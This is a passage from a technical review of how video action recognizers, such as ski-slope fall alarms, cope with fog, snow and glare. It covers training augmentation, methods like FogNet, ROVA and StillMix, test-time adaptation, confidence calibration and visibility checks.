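The computation required is a practical obstacle. Muglikar and colleagues' method takes about 0.06 seconds for an image of 512 by 512 pixels on a powerful graphics card, or about 17 images a second. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, a full 4K frame would take nearly two seconds. *Real-World Adverse Weather Image Restoration via Dual-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a delay of 570 milliseconds for a system that runs several specialized models, long enough for 14 new frames to arrive at 25 frames a second. On FogAct, placing LDR in front of OST raised the computation from 141 billion to 776 billion operations per clip and produced a gain of a tenth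 of a point.

A fall alarm can tolerate a delay of a second or two, but its processing has to keep up with the camera. Restoring only a small crop around each skier would solve most of this problem, since a 512-pixel square easily holds a skier 170 pixels tall. But the detector would have to find the skier in the unrestored frame, so restoration could help only the classifier.

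## Training recognizers for bad conditions

An alternative to cleaning the video is to change the recognizer by training it on clips degraded by fog, snow or glare. The cheapest way to do this is data augmentation, in which software degrades clear training clips and keeps their labels.

### Adding fog to the training clips

In the earlier fall alarm example, an alarm trained only on clear clips has a threshold of 40. It misses a fall when fog halves the contrast, because the fall's score drops from 60 to 30. A turn scores 20 in clear air and 10 in the same fog. An alarm trained on both clear and foggy clips can use a threshold between 20 and 30, which labels all four events correctly.

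This solution fails in thicker fog. At a third of the normal contrast, a fall scores 20, the same as a turn in clear air, so no single threshold works in both conditions. The recognizer also has to measure the contrast and judge the movement relative to it, which it can only learn from training clips that cover both clear and foggy weather.

In a harsher version of this training, Yi and colleagues trained a small 3D convolutional network on 40 Kinetics classes, each time adding one corruption at the middle severity to every training video. They then tested each network on clean video and on all twelve corruptions.

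| Training video | Clean | Fog | Rain | Contrast | Average of 12 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.9 | 39.0 | 70.0 | 54.0 | 65.8 |
| Fog | 41.6 | 55.7 | 46.3 | 52.5 | 41.8 |
| Rain | 73.7 | 36.8 | 74.9 | 55.3 | 63.1 |
| Contrast | 49.6 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 67.1 | 47.5 |
| Brightness | 71.2 | 33.2 | 63.2 | 48.7 | 59.8 |

*Accuracy in per cent on the test conditions named in the columns.*

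Training on fog raised accuracy in fog by 17 points but lowered accuracy on clean video by 37. Of the twelve networks trained on a single corruption, ten were less accurate on clean video than the network trained on clean video, and nine were less accurate than that network on average across the corruptions.

At a site with fog 10% of the time, the clean-trained network would average 74.9% accuracy and the fog-trained one 43.0%. The fog-trained network would be more accurate only if more than 69% of the footage were foggy. A resort could run both and use a visibility sensor to switch between them, which would raise the average to 76.6%.

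Training on one corruption didn't help much with similar-looking ones either. Fog mainly lowers contrast, yet the network trained on low contrast scored 38.9% in fog, no better than the network trained on clean data.

A resort would probably get better results than these, because every training video was corrupted, whereas the usual practice is to alter only some of the clips. On FogAct, the dataset filmed with a fog machine, the recognizer ActionCLIP scored 75.0% on foggy clips after training on foggy clips alone. In the main results by Liu and colleagues, it scored 75.7% after training on clean and foggy clips together, so including the clean clips did not lower its accuracy in fog.

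A resort can add software fog equally to clips of falls and turns, an advantage over real foggy footage. If most of the real foggy clips show falls, perhaps because staff save footage mainly after accidents, the recognizer may learn to treat fog as a sign of a fall.

### Why noise in every frame can backfire

Adding random noise to training pictures often makes image classifiers more robust. But when Yi and colleagues trained video recognizers with flickering noise, accuracy fell for ten of the twelve corruptions and rose only for shot noise and rain. With the stronger of two noise levels, accuracy on clean Mini Kinetics video fell from 66.2% to 57.8%, and accuracy in fog fell from 40.5% to 14.0%.

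One conjecture is that the changing noise adds false movement, which damages the real movement information. This is plausible for clean video, but it doesn't explain the fog result well. Mini SSV2 depends more on movement than Mini Kinetics does, so false movement should have hurt it more. Instead, accuracy in fog fell by a third on Mini SSV2 and by two thirds on Mini Kinetics.

A simpler explanation for the fog result is that a network trained on noisy video learns to ignore faint differences. If the noise level of 0.2 is on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), it equals about 51 of the 256 brightness levels, while the skier 50 metres away in the earlier fog example differs from the snow by only 25. Training the same network with one fixed noise pattern per clip would distinguish between the two explanations, because a fixed pattern hides faint detail without adding movement.

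### Convolutional networks and transformers

Schiappa and colleagues found that training on altered clips can help at least some networks. They took networks pretrained on Kinetics and trained them further on UCF101 with one of four kinds of alteration. Spatial alteration added noise or rotated the frames, temporal alteration shuffled, froze or skipped frames, and mixed alteration combined the two. The fourth kind, PixMix, blends images with fractals and similar patterns.

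They then tested the networks on UCF101-DS, their collection of real clips with unusual conditions. A score above 1 in the table means that the altered training clips helped.

| Network | Type | Spatial | Temporal | Mixed | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| X3D | Convolutional | 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| R2D1 | Convolutional | 0.86 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.37 |
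| MViT | Transformer | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Under the printed formula, MViT's score of 0.08 means it was about half as accurate as the version trained on clean clips. Schiappa and colleagues conclude that this kind of training helps convolutional networks more than transformers.

That conclusion is too broad for weather. ActionCLIP is also built on a transformer, and training on foggy clips raised its accuracy in fog by 15 points. The difference may be that ActionCLIP trained on the condition it later met, whereas MViT trained on noise, rotation and shuffled frames and was then tested on costumes, night scenes and odd camera angles. MViT's large loss could also come from unsuitable training settings. The test included only one transformer, so it's hard to tell what caused the loss.

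The same distinction partly explains why these results differ from those of Yi and colleagues, whose networks nearly all improved on the corruption they trained on but mostly lost accuracy elsewhere. Pretraining and varied severity probably account for some of the remaining difference. Schiappa's networks were pretrained on clean Kinetics video, then trained on several alterations at three severities instead of one corruption at one severity.

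Results with PixMix give some support to the false-movement conjecture. Schiappa's team used a different fractal for every frame, which makes the video flicker, and two of the four networks did much worse when trained this way. But ResNet50 improved, so flicker in training isn't always harmful.

### Learning from matched clean and foggy clips

FogNet, the recognizer that Liu and colleagues designed for FogAct, uses the clean clip as a guide to what the foggy one shows. During training, it takes eight frames from a foggy clip and the matching eight from its clean counterpart. CLIP's image network turns each frame into a feature vector (a list of numbers).

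FogNet then compares each vector with all 16 and replaces it with a weighted average of them. If *s*ᵢ is the similarity to vector *i*, that vector's weight is

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*₁₆)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foggy frame's vector has a similarity of 3 to itself and to its clean counterpart, and 0 to the other 14 vectors. Those two vectors then supply 74% of the average. Liu and colleagues call this step fog-aware selection. It pulls the foggy vector towards what the two recordings have in common.

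FogNet then performs mutual enhancement. For each clean frame, it averages the foggy vectors, giving more weight to those that best match the clean frame, and adds the result to the foggy vector for that moment. It also does the reverse, using foggy frames to update the clean vectors.

The last step, cross-stream alignment, trains FogNet to match each foggy frame with the clean frame from the same moment. With *s*ᵢⱼ as the similarity between foggy frame *i* and clean frame *j*, the penalty is

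*L*(time) = −(1/8) × Σᵢ log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) ].

The paper omits the minus sign, but training that minimizes the penalty needs it. The penalty is log 8, or about 2.08, if all the clean frames look equally similar, and it falls to about 0.11 if the right frame gets 90% of the weight every time. All eight frames usually share the same background, so FogNet can't match them by scenery. Its vectors have to record what the body is doing at each moment, which is also the information a fall alarm needs.

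The total training loss is

*L* = *L*(foggy) + 0.4 × *L*(clean) + 0.1 × *L*(time).

*L*(foggy) is small when the foggy clip's vector is close to the sentence that names its action and far from the other sentences. *L*(clean) measures the same thing for the clean clip. After training, FogNet needs only the foggy video and uses its vectors in both roles in the first two steps.

Selection alone raised accuracy from ActionCLIP's 75.0% to 86.9%, alignment alone to 84.1%, and mutual enhancement alone to 79.4%. Selection and enhancement together gave 88.1%. Adding alignment raised this to 88.7%, which is only about six more test clips classified correctly and could be chance. Selection also provided most of the gain with two smaller image networks.

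The 75.0% starting point comes from a version of ActionCLIP trained only on foggy clips, while FogNet was trained on both kinds. FogNet's lead is 13 points over the 75.7% that ActionCLIP reached when trained on both kinds. FogNet needs almost no extra computation in use, at 143 billion operations per clip against 141 billion for ActionCLIP.

The main obstacle is the need for matched pairs of clear and foggy clips. A resort can create them by adding simulated fog to its clear clips. When both training and test fog were simulated, FogNet averaged 83.2% over three collections, against 79.0% for OST, the best existing recognizer in that test. But after training with simulated fog, it scored only 71.5% on the fog machine's clips.

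Paired clips with and without glare are easier to record, using two side-by-side cameras with different exposure settings, but the cameras would need to be closely synchronized. Eight frames spread over a one-second fall are an eighth of a second apart, so a delay of a tenth of a second between the cameras would match most frames with the wrong moment.

### Rewarding the same answer in good and bad conditions

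ROVA, a training method by He and colleagues, compares a video-language model's answers to the same question about a clean video and a degraded copy, whereas FogNet compares internal features. For each copy, ROVA picks weather, lighting, camera shake or occlusion at random, adds that effect to the frames and shuffles their order.

The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. It earns a reward of

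*R* = format + accuracy + 0.3 × (same reasoning) + 0.7 × (same answer).

The first two terms are each 1 or 0, depending on whether the response follows the required layout and whether it is correct. The other two measure agreement between the clean and degraded versions. GPT-4o judges this and can give half marks for the reasoning.

The model produces a group of responses to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Each response's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 3, 3, 1 and 1 become +1, +1, −1 and −1.

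A weakness of this reward is that a model giving the same wrong answer to both videos still earns the full point for agreement, or 2 out of a possible 3. He and colleagues tried a version that compares the answer for the degraded video with a correct answer whenever the answer for the clean video is wrong. That version scored 0.46 on their benchmark, slightly below the simpler reward's 0.47.

ROVA also selects its training examples by difficulty. The model itself rates each example, and the software discards those the model confidently rates easy. The software sets aside the ones that are too hard and tries them again later. At each step, it discards or sets aside about 13% of the examples.

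| Model | Clean video, before and after | All disturbances, before and after | Weather, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.33 → 0.47 | 0.34 → 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL 13B | 0.53 → 0.56 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.42 → 0.54 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.31 → 0.40 | 0.33 → 0.40 |
| Embodied-R 7B | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.50 | 0.43 → 0.51 |

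*Share of questions answered correctly on PVRBench, before and after ROVA training.*

Every model improved by 7 to 15 points in bad weather without losing accuracy on clean video, unlike the fog-trained network of Yi and colleagues. Under disturbances, the small Qwen model kept 89% of its clean score, up from 65%. The paper gives different accuracies for this model elsewhere, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

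Training the small Qwen model with ROVA took 134.4 GPU-hours, compared with 71.6 for the same kind of reinforcement learning without the degraded copies. The model answers everything twice, and producing those answers takes about 70% of the training time.

The most useful result for a resort is that training transferred to unfamiliar disturbances. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on two kinds of disturbance at a time and tested it on all four. When the training left out weather, the model scored 0.532 in weather, about 0.01 less than when the training included it. Training with random masks instead gave about 0.47. All the disturbances come from the same software, though, so this doesn't show transfer to real snow.

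Stronger corruption gave lower accuracy in a test after the first round of training: 40.2% with disturbances at strength 0.5, 39.1% at 0.7 and 36.8% at 0.9. Very strong corruption can hide the evidence needed to answer. The same would happen with a fall alarm if fog added by software completely hid the skier but the clip was still labeled "fall", because the alarm could only learn to guess.

A resort that copied ROVA would also need to leave out the frame shuffling. Rewarding a model for giving the same answer when the frames are out of order would teach a fall alarm to ignore whether the skier fell or got up, though it may be harmless for a question about which building is on the left.

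### Breaking the link between background and action

StillMix, the method that Li and colleagues developed against scene bias, begins by finding pictures that give the action away without any movement. They train a network to name the action from a single frame and collect the frames on which it is most confident. They then blend one of these frames, as a still picture, into a clip of some other action:

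new clip = *λ* × original clip + (1 − *λ*) × still frame.

The mixed clip keeps the original clip's label. If a still frame of a snowy piste appears faintly behind someone cooking and the label is still "cooking", the network learns that snow doesn't always mean skiing. The still frame is the same throughout the clip, so it adds no false movement and only weakens the real movement by the factor *λ*.

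The table compares StillMix with two methods that paste the moving person onto other backgrounds. All results are for Swin-T, the small video transformer used in the earlier tests of scene bias.

| Training method | Ordinary Kinetics clips | New backgrounds (SCUBA) | Frozen person (SCUFO, lower is better) | Real clips in rare places (ARAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0 | 41.7 | 18.2 | 60.2 |
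| ActorCutMix | 74.0 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 61.2 |
| FAME | 73.8 | 48.8 | 21.3 | 60.4 |
| StillMix | 73.9 | 44.1 | 5.5 | 62.5 |

StillMix helps most on the frozen clips, where it removes most of the correct guesses based on clothing, equipment and pose. The gain on real clips in unusual places is only 2.3 points. Li and colleagues trained each network on Kinetics only once, so differences of about a point between methods may be due to chance. The extra network adds about 8% to the training time.

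For a fall alarm, StillMix could weaken a false link between falls and safety netting. But it might also weaken the link between falls and a person lying on the snow, which is good evidence of a fall even in a single frame. StillMix would select such frames and blend them into clips of ordinary skiing. A resort could avoid this by collecting still frames only from footage of empty slopes.

StillMix's blending formula has the same form as the equation for fog, with *λ* in place of the transmission and a still picture in place of the uniform veil. It might therefore also help a recognizer cope with low contrast, but Li and colleagues didn't test it in bad weather.

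### Pretraining and unfamiliar domains

Pretraining on a large video collection, which requires no knowledge of the weather, helped some networks far more than others in tests on UCF101 by Schiappa and colleagues. With pretraining, retained accuracy averaged over their five families of disturbance rose from 73% to 86% for the transformer MViT, while the change for the four convolutional networks ranged from −5 to +1 percentage points.

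Those averages understate the benefit. X3D kept 68% of its clean accuracy under disturbances, down from 73%, but the scores imply that its clean accuracy rose from about 59% to 83%. Its accuracy under disturbances therefore improved from roughly 43% to 57%. The disturbances did not include weather.

Ten of the recognizers that Liu and colleagues tested on FogAct started from the same version of CLIP, yet their accuracy ranged from 13.4% to 83.2%. Accuracy evidently depended heavily on how the designers adapted CLIP to video and how well that adaptation suited a small dataset.

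*Diffusion-Based Action Recognition Generalizes to Untrained Domains* (2025) trains a recognizer on features from Stable Video Diffusion, a model that generates video by gradually removing noise, and keeps that model's weights fixed. The tests include recognizing actions in animal species missing from training and moving from third-person to first-person video. Recognition held up better under such changes with features from earlier steps of the generation process. A fixed generator would suit a resort with few clips of its own, but a change of species is quite different from a loss of contrast, so the results may not carry over to bad weather.

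Large general models also still need suitable training clips. *VideoNet* (2026) is a dataset of field-specific actions, such as figure-skating jumps that differ in whether the skater uses the toe pick. Showing vision-language models a few example clips before the question raised their accuracy by an average of only 2.9 points. *VideoNet* also reports collecting 160,000 training clips for such actions. Telling a fall from a hard turn is a similarly fine distinction, so adding a few examples to a prompt probably won't be enough for a resort.

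Training a model on some domains so that it works in others is called domain generalization. Here a domain can be a place, a camera angle or a type of weather. *VUDG* (2025) is a dataset made for this problem in video understanding. One common goal, which Li and colleagues use to explain StillMix, is to choose the recognizer *F* whose loss in its worst environment *e* is smallest:

*F*\* = argmin over *F* of max over *e* of E[loss(*F*(*x*ₑ), *y*ₑ)].

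In the table by Yi and colleagues, the clean-trained network's lower result across clear and foggy video is 39.0%, and the fog-trained network's is 41.6%. Choosing by the worst case would therefore favor the fog-trained network, even though it loses 37 points in clear weather. StillMix replaces the worst case with an average over randomly chosen still frames. For a resort, it would make more sense to weight the average by how often each condition occurs and how many falls happen in it.

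Video generators might also turn clear clips into snowy ones, with flakes that drift naturally from frame to frame. That would give FogNet or ROVA their matched pairs without a fog machine. But the generator could change the action as well. The deraining method based on a video generator sometimes altered the scene, and a generated copy of a fall could show the skier staying upright under the label "fall", so someone would have to check the clips.

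### What each method needs to know about the site

| Method | Knowledge of the weather | Footage needed |
|---|---|---|
| One added corruption | The type, and roughly how strong it gets | Existing clear clips |
| Mixed corruptions or PixMix | None | Existing clear clips |
| FogNet | That fog is the problem, and how thick it gets | Matched clean and foggy clips from the relevant camera angles |
| ROVA | Broad types only | About 32,500 training examples, none from the site |
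| StillMix | None, and no tested benefit in bad weather | Existing clips with varied actions |
| Pretraining | None | Labelled clips of the resort's own actions |

Guessing the weather wrong does the most harm when a recognizer is trained with only one added corruption. In the test by Yi and colleagues, training with low contrast lowered the score on clean video by 29 points and did not help in fog. Mixing several corruptions lowers that risk if many clips stay clean. Of the methods tested in simulated weather, ROVA requires the least knowledge of local conditions, but it uses a large language model and takes twice the usual computation to train, which may be more than a fall alarm needs.

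Most resorts know roughly what weather to expect and where each camera will hang, but not how thick the fog will be in front of it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, FogNet lost more accuracy from training on a single viewpoint than ActionCLIP lost from unfamiliar fog. Clear-weather clips from the actual camera positions, filmed before the season's first storm, are therefore probably worth collecting before any foggy ones.

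## Adapting after deployment and noticing failure

A recognizer can keep learning from a resort camera's unlabelled video after installation, which is called test-time adaptation. This could help in weather that the training clips didn't cover. But without correct answers to learn from, the recognizer can also get worse, possibly without anyone noticing.

### How ViTTA works

Lin, Mirza and colleagues (2022), in *Video Test-Time Adaptation for Action Recognition*, introduced ViTTA, an early method made for video. Before deployment, the software runs the training videos through the network and stores the mean and variance of the features (the numbers the network computes internally) in the last two of its four blocks. When video *i* arrives, the software computes the same statistics for it and adds them to a running average:

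*μ*ᵢ = 0.1 × *μ*(video *i*) + 0.9 × *μ*ᵢ₋₁

It treats the variance the same way. The alignment loss measures how far the running statistics are from the stored ones, *μ*₀ and *σ*₀²:

*L*(align) = Σ ( |*μ*ᵢ − *μ*₀| + |*σ*ᵢ² − *σ*₀²| ), added up over the chosen layers.

ViTTA also takes two different sets of frames from the same video and penalizes any difference between the network's label probabilities for the two sets. The total loss is *L*(align) + 0.1 × *L*(agree). One training step on this loss updates all the network's weights before it labels the video.

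In the earlier fall alarm example, fog halves the contrast, so a turn scores 10 and a fall 30. The running mean drops to half the stored mean. If adaptation then doubles every value, the turn scores 20 and the fall 60 again, and the old threshold of 40 works. Adaptation also doubles the sensor noise, so it can't help once the noise hides the difference between a turn and a fall.

| Network and test set | Clean | Low contrast, before and after ViTTA | Rain, before and after ViTTA |
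|---|---|---|---|
| TANet, UCF101 | 96.7 | 62.7 → 86.8 | 81.4 → 93.1 |
| TANet, Something-Something V2 | 60.0 | 23.2 → 42.1 | 41.1 → 51.0 |
| TANet, Kinetics-400 | 71.6 | 25.7 → 46.8 | 48.2 → 61.9 |
| Video Swin, UCF101 | 97.3 | 81.6 → 86.9 | 90.7 → 93.2 |
| Video Swin, Something-Something V2 | 66.4 | 45.8 → 53.2 | 49.0 → 59.9 |
| Video Swin, Kinetics-400 | 75.3 | 45.8 → 54.5 | 57.1 → 66.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent at the highest of five severities. TANet is a convolutional network and Video Swin a transformer.*

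In low contrast, TANet gained about 20 points and Video Swin, which had lost less, gained 5 to 9. Most of the gain came from alignment, which raised TANet from 51.4% to 75.6% over all twelve corruptions on UCF101 with a single set of frames. The second set and the agreement rule added less than three points. The twelve corruptions don't include fog, snow or overexposure, and low contrast is the closest to fog. ViTTA hardly helped against heavy video compression on Kinetics (13.9% to 14.2% for TANet), probably because compression discards detail instead of shifting it.

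### Later methods, with and without sound

Many newer methods use sound as well as pictures. They are usually tested on Kinetics50-C with a degraded picture and clean sound. The table gives results from *Representation Editing for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation*, which proposes a method called FIRE. Tent, an older method, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. READ adjusts only the layer that combines sound and picture.

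| Method | Snow | Fog | Brightness | Contrast | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.9 | 44.7 | 75.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Tent | 61.8 | 33.7 | 76.0 | 51.2 | 60.1 |
| READ | 64.0 | 56.3 | 76.3 | 53.6 | 63.4 |
| FIRE | 68.7 | 67.3 | 76.6 | 61.4 | 68.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent at the highest severity.*

FIRE leaves the original network unchanged and trains small add-on modules after each of its layers. Like ViTTA, it moves the feature statistics closer to stored training values. Removing that part lowered performance by five points, more than removing any other part.

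*Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaPGC, which keeps a running statistical description of each action. It raised accuracy from 46.7% to 67.4% in fog and from 61.6% to 67.1% in snow. The team also removed the picture from 50 to 90% of the videos, and the scores imply that the unadapted network gets about 47% right from sound alone. Its accuracy in fog was about the same, so the foggy picture contributed almost nothing before adaptation. The 20-point gain shows that the picture still held plenty of information.

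With the sound degraded as well as the video, FIRE raised accuracy from 20.4% without adaptation to 45.7% in fog, and from 29.4% to 44.5% in snow. These figures are probably a better guide to how a ski slope camera would perform than those with clean sound, because its microphone would pick up mostly wind in a storm.

All of this is synthetic weather. Sacilotti, dos Santos and Almeida (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts*, tested natural shifts by training on one video collection and adapting to another. Their method, TADD, trains a small module on top of CLIP and keeps its predictions close to those of two frozen models. In twelve tests with eight everyday actions, ViTTA averaged 38.9%, against 36.2% for the same starting model without adaptation and 41.3% for plain CLIP. TADD averaged 47.8%. (These averages come from the individual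 scores, which the paper's printed averages don't match.)

In three of the twelve tests, TADD was adapted to ARID, the dataset filmed in the dark, and it reached only about 31% accuracy in each, compared with 12.5% for guessing. TADD also averages the features of all the frames, so it gives the same result whether a clip is played forwards or backwards, which is a serious weakness for telling a fall from a turn.

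### How adaptation goes wrong outdoors

**Errors that reinforce themselves.** Suppose a recognizer gives a fall filmed in fog a 60% chance of being a turn. Tent has no label to show that this is wrong, so it adjusts the network to raise the 60%, and the next fall in fog is more likely to be classified as a turn. This may be why Tent lowered accuracy in fog by 11 points in the table.

The damage builds up if nobody resets the network. *Decoupling Stability and Plasticity for Multi-Modal Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) applied the 15 picture corruptions one after another. By the last one, Tent's accuracy was 3.4%, compared with 61.9% without adaptation and 2% for guessing among 50 actions. Even on brightness, the mildest corruption, Tent had dropped to 40.4%, compared with 75.2% without adaptation.

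DASP, the method that paper proposes, averaged 65.3% over the sequence, as good as when it started afresh each time. It checks whether the picture or the sound has degraded by measuring how much the features duplicate each other, then trains a separate module for the degraded one only. The check compares sound with picture, so it could miss a storm that degrades both equally.

DASP also rewards the network for spreading its labels evenly over the actions in a batch, a common safeguard against giving every clip the same label. On a slope where 99 events in 100 are turns, this pushes the network to label some turns as falls. Zhang and colleagues' adaptation method for matching videos to captions has a similar drawback. It lowers the scores of captions that come up too often, but in a fall alarm "turn" should come up nearly every time.

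Actions missing from the training data are another source of confident errors. For a fall alarm trained on skiers, these would include the movements of sledges, dogs and snowmobiles. In one comparison in *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025), a score combining accuracy with detection of unfamiliar actions fell from 37.3 without adaptation to 16.9 with Tent, while the paper's own method scored 60.6.

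A long stretch of one action can make alignment correct for fog that isn't there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that turns average 20, falls average 60, and the alarm's training set has as many falls as turns, so the stored mean is 40. In fog that halves the contrast, the same mix of clips averages 20. But a clear day with only turns also averages 20. Alignment can't tell these cases apart, so it doubles the values on the clear day too, and ordinary turns score 40, which is the alarm's threshold.

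Lin and colleagues tested something close to this by sorting the videos by action. On UCF101, ViTTA with TANet scored 71.4%, down from 78.2% in random order but well above the 51.4% without adaptation. Tent scored 17.1%. With Video Swin on Something-Something, ViTTA's gain almost vanished (43.0%, against 42.2% without adaptation). TADD did slightly better on sorted videos than on shuffled ones. A sorted test eventually includes every action, whereas a camera on a ski slope records mostly turns all season.

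A resort could avoid much of the problem by computing the stored statistics from its own clear-weather footage, including the usual mix of skiing, because the source of the statistics affects performance. Using statistics from Something-Something to adapt to UCF101 lowered ViTTA's score from 78.2% to 65.6%.

**Weather that changes within minutes.** The last seven videos account for about half of ViTTA's running average, so with a clip every ten seconds, the statistics would reflect a fog bank in about a minute. The network's weights take longer to adapt, since accuracy kept rising quickly until ViTTA had processed about 1,000 videos, which would take nearly three hours at that rate.

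In one experiment, Lin and colleagues switched noise on and off about every 500 videos. ViTTA recovered its normal accuracy in the clean periods and improved from one noisy period to the next. In a second experiment, each video had a randomly chosen corruption or none, so conditions changed faster than they would in any real weather. ViTTA's gain for TANet on UCF101 shrank from 27 points to 11.5, and its gain for Video Swin on Kinetics was only 0.2 points. A fog bank that lasts twenty minutes would change conditions at a rate between those of the two experiments.

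Maharana and colleagues save copies of the adapted layer, each with the average colour and variation of the pictures it adapted to and similar figures for the sound. When similar conditions return, their software loads the matching copy. In a hard test with 15 conditions that affected both sound and picture, their method lost 2.9% to forgetting, while READ lost 27.9%. A resort could save Monday's fog settings and reuse them on Thursday, though low sun or a newly groomed slope would also change the colours.

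**Updates from a single clip.** Larger batches give steadier statistics, but an alarm can't wait to collect them. When Sacilotti and colleagues cut the batch from two videos to one, the video method ST2ST fell from 79.7% to 17.2%, and BATCLIP, which adapts CLIP, fell from 89.0% to 66.4%. Single-clip updates can work with the right method, as TADD scored 88.6% with one video. ViTTA scored 83.2%, below the 85.6% that the starting model reached without adaptation.

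No test appears to cover clipped snow or a skier hidden in a whiteout. In the closest test, AdaPGC had no picture for most of the videos and gained only 0.9 to 1.7 points, compared with 20 in fog. A badly clipped picture leaves nothing to adapt to, so the best hope is to notice the problem and stop relying on the camera.

### A failure that accuracy hides

An alarm can fail badly in fog without any visible change in its accuracy. The numbers in this example are invented.

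| | Clear weather | Fog | Whole season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Falls | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Falls missed | 45 (5%) | 60 (60%) | 105 (10.5%) |
| Turns wrongly flagged | 1,782 (2%) | 99 (1%) | 1,881 (1.9%) |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

Fog lowers all the movement scores, so the alarm misses twelve times as large a share of falls as it does without fog. Its accuracy still rises slightly because it also flags fewer turns by mistake, and turns make up 99% of the clips.

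A drop in how often the alarm goes off can be a warning sign of failure, and noticing it doesn't require labels. The alarm goes off 29 times per thousand clips in clear weather and 14 times in fog. Good snow and careful skiers could also lower the rate, so a drop is only a reason to look more closely.

### Can the alarm's own confidence warn of trouble?

Most recognizers give each label a probability, and an alarm could hold back when the highest one is low. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that labels given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Uncertainty-sensitive Activity Recognition* (2021) argued for testing activity recognizers on this as well as on accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) gives as

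ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracy in group *m* − average confidence in group *m*|,

where each of the groups holds the *n*ₘ predictions with similar confidence, out of *n* in total. Suppose 80 of 100 foggy clips have an average confidence of 95% but only 60% are right, and the other 20 have 60% confidence and 50% are right. The error is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30, which is very poor.

A fall alarm can have a low error and still miss most falls. In the season above, an alarm that reported 98% confidence for every foggy clip would have an error of 0.004 but miss 60% of the falls. A resort should therefore calculate the error separately for clips that show falls.

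Fog can also make a simple alarm more confident as the evidence disappears. Suppose the fall alarm turns its movement score *x* into a probability of a fall with

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*x* − 40) / 10)).

A turn in clear air scores 20, so the alarm classifies it as a turn with 88% confidence. A fall in fog that cuts contrast to a twentieth of its clear-air level scores 3, and the alarm classifies it as a turn with 98% confidence. Any confidence threshold that flags the foggy clip will also flag most of the clear ones.

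No published test appears to measure how reliable an action recognizer's confidence is in fog, snow or glare. The closest evidence comes from models that answer questions about pictures and video. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions about videos. Accepting only confident answers cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, and the model still answered 63.7% of the questions.

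Ortiz then gave the model 6 frames of each video instead of 18. Its median confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that confidence doesn't track the available evidence. That seems a little harsh, because the same threshold did hold back more answers with fewer frames. The model answered 53.7% of the questions, and its error rate was still about 9%. Removing frames also differs from fogging them, because the remaining frames are still clear.

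Other models' confidence scores give no usable sign of failure. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered 2,000 questions about pictures with an average confidence of 0.999 but got only 55.6% right. A confidence check would have accepted every answer. The paper suggests that this may be partly due to how it computed confidence for such short answers, and it found no single threshold that worked across tasks. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) also cites earlier work that found such models severely overconfident.

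### Checking the picture and setting thresholds to match

A fixed camera can check visibility without involving the recognizer. Suppose a resort puts up two identical black-and-white boards, 10 and 50 metres from the camera. Fog shrinks the difference between a board's black and white halves in proportion to the transmission. Dividing the far board's contrast by the near board's also cancels the exposure and the daylight, if both boards are in the same light:

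far contrast / near contrast = exp(−*β* × 40).

In the earlier fog, with *β* = 0.03 per metre, the ratio is 0.30. Software must convert the pixel levels back into amounts of light before dividing. The ratio gives the transmission *t* at any distance, and the alarm's threshold can be set to 40 × *t*.

For a skier 10 metres away, the threshold drops from 40 to about 30. At 50 metres it drops to about 9, between a turn at 4.5 and a fall at 13.4. The margin on either side is then about 4.5 levels, and sensor noise is two or three, so the alarm would make frequent mistakes at 50 metres and do little better than chance at 100.

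In falling snow, the threshold should rise instead. Any flicker on a fixed board comes from flakes and noise. If flakes add 25 levels, a turn scores 45 and a fall 85, so the threshold should rise to 65. To detect glare, software can count the pure white pixels in and around each skier. It can also send a cleaning alert when one patch of the lens stays blurred for minutes.

None of these checks would reveal a front end that fails to find people. A resort could compare the number of skiers the camera detects with the number who pass the lift gates. If the gates count 400 people in an hour and the camera detects 150 on the only run down, the alarm can't be working properly, however high its confidence. These checks follow from optics and counting, but nobody appears to have tested them with a fall alarm.

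Setting a threshold for each condition also requires footage of falls in that condition, some of it staged. Measuring visibility in metres would at least let resorts pool their results. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) studies the accuracy, confidence and abstention of vision-language models along a physical visibility scale.

### Handing over to a person or another sensor

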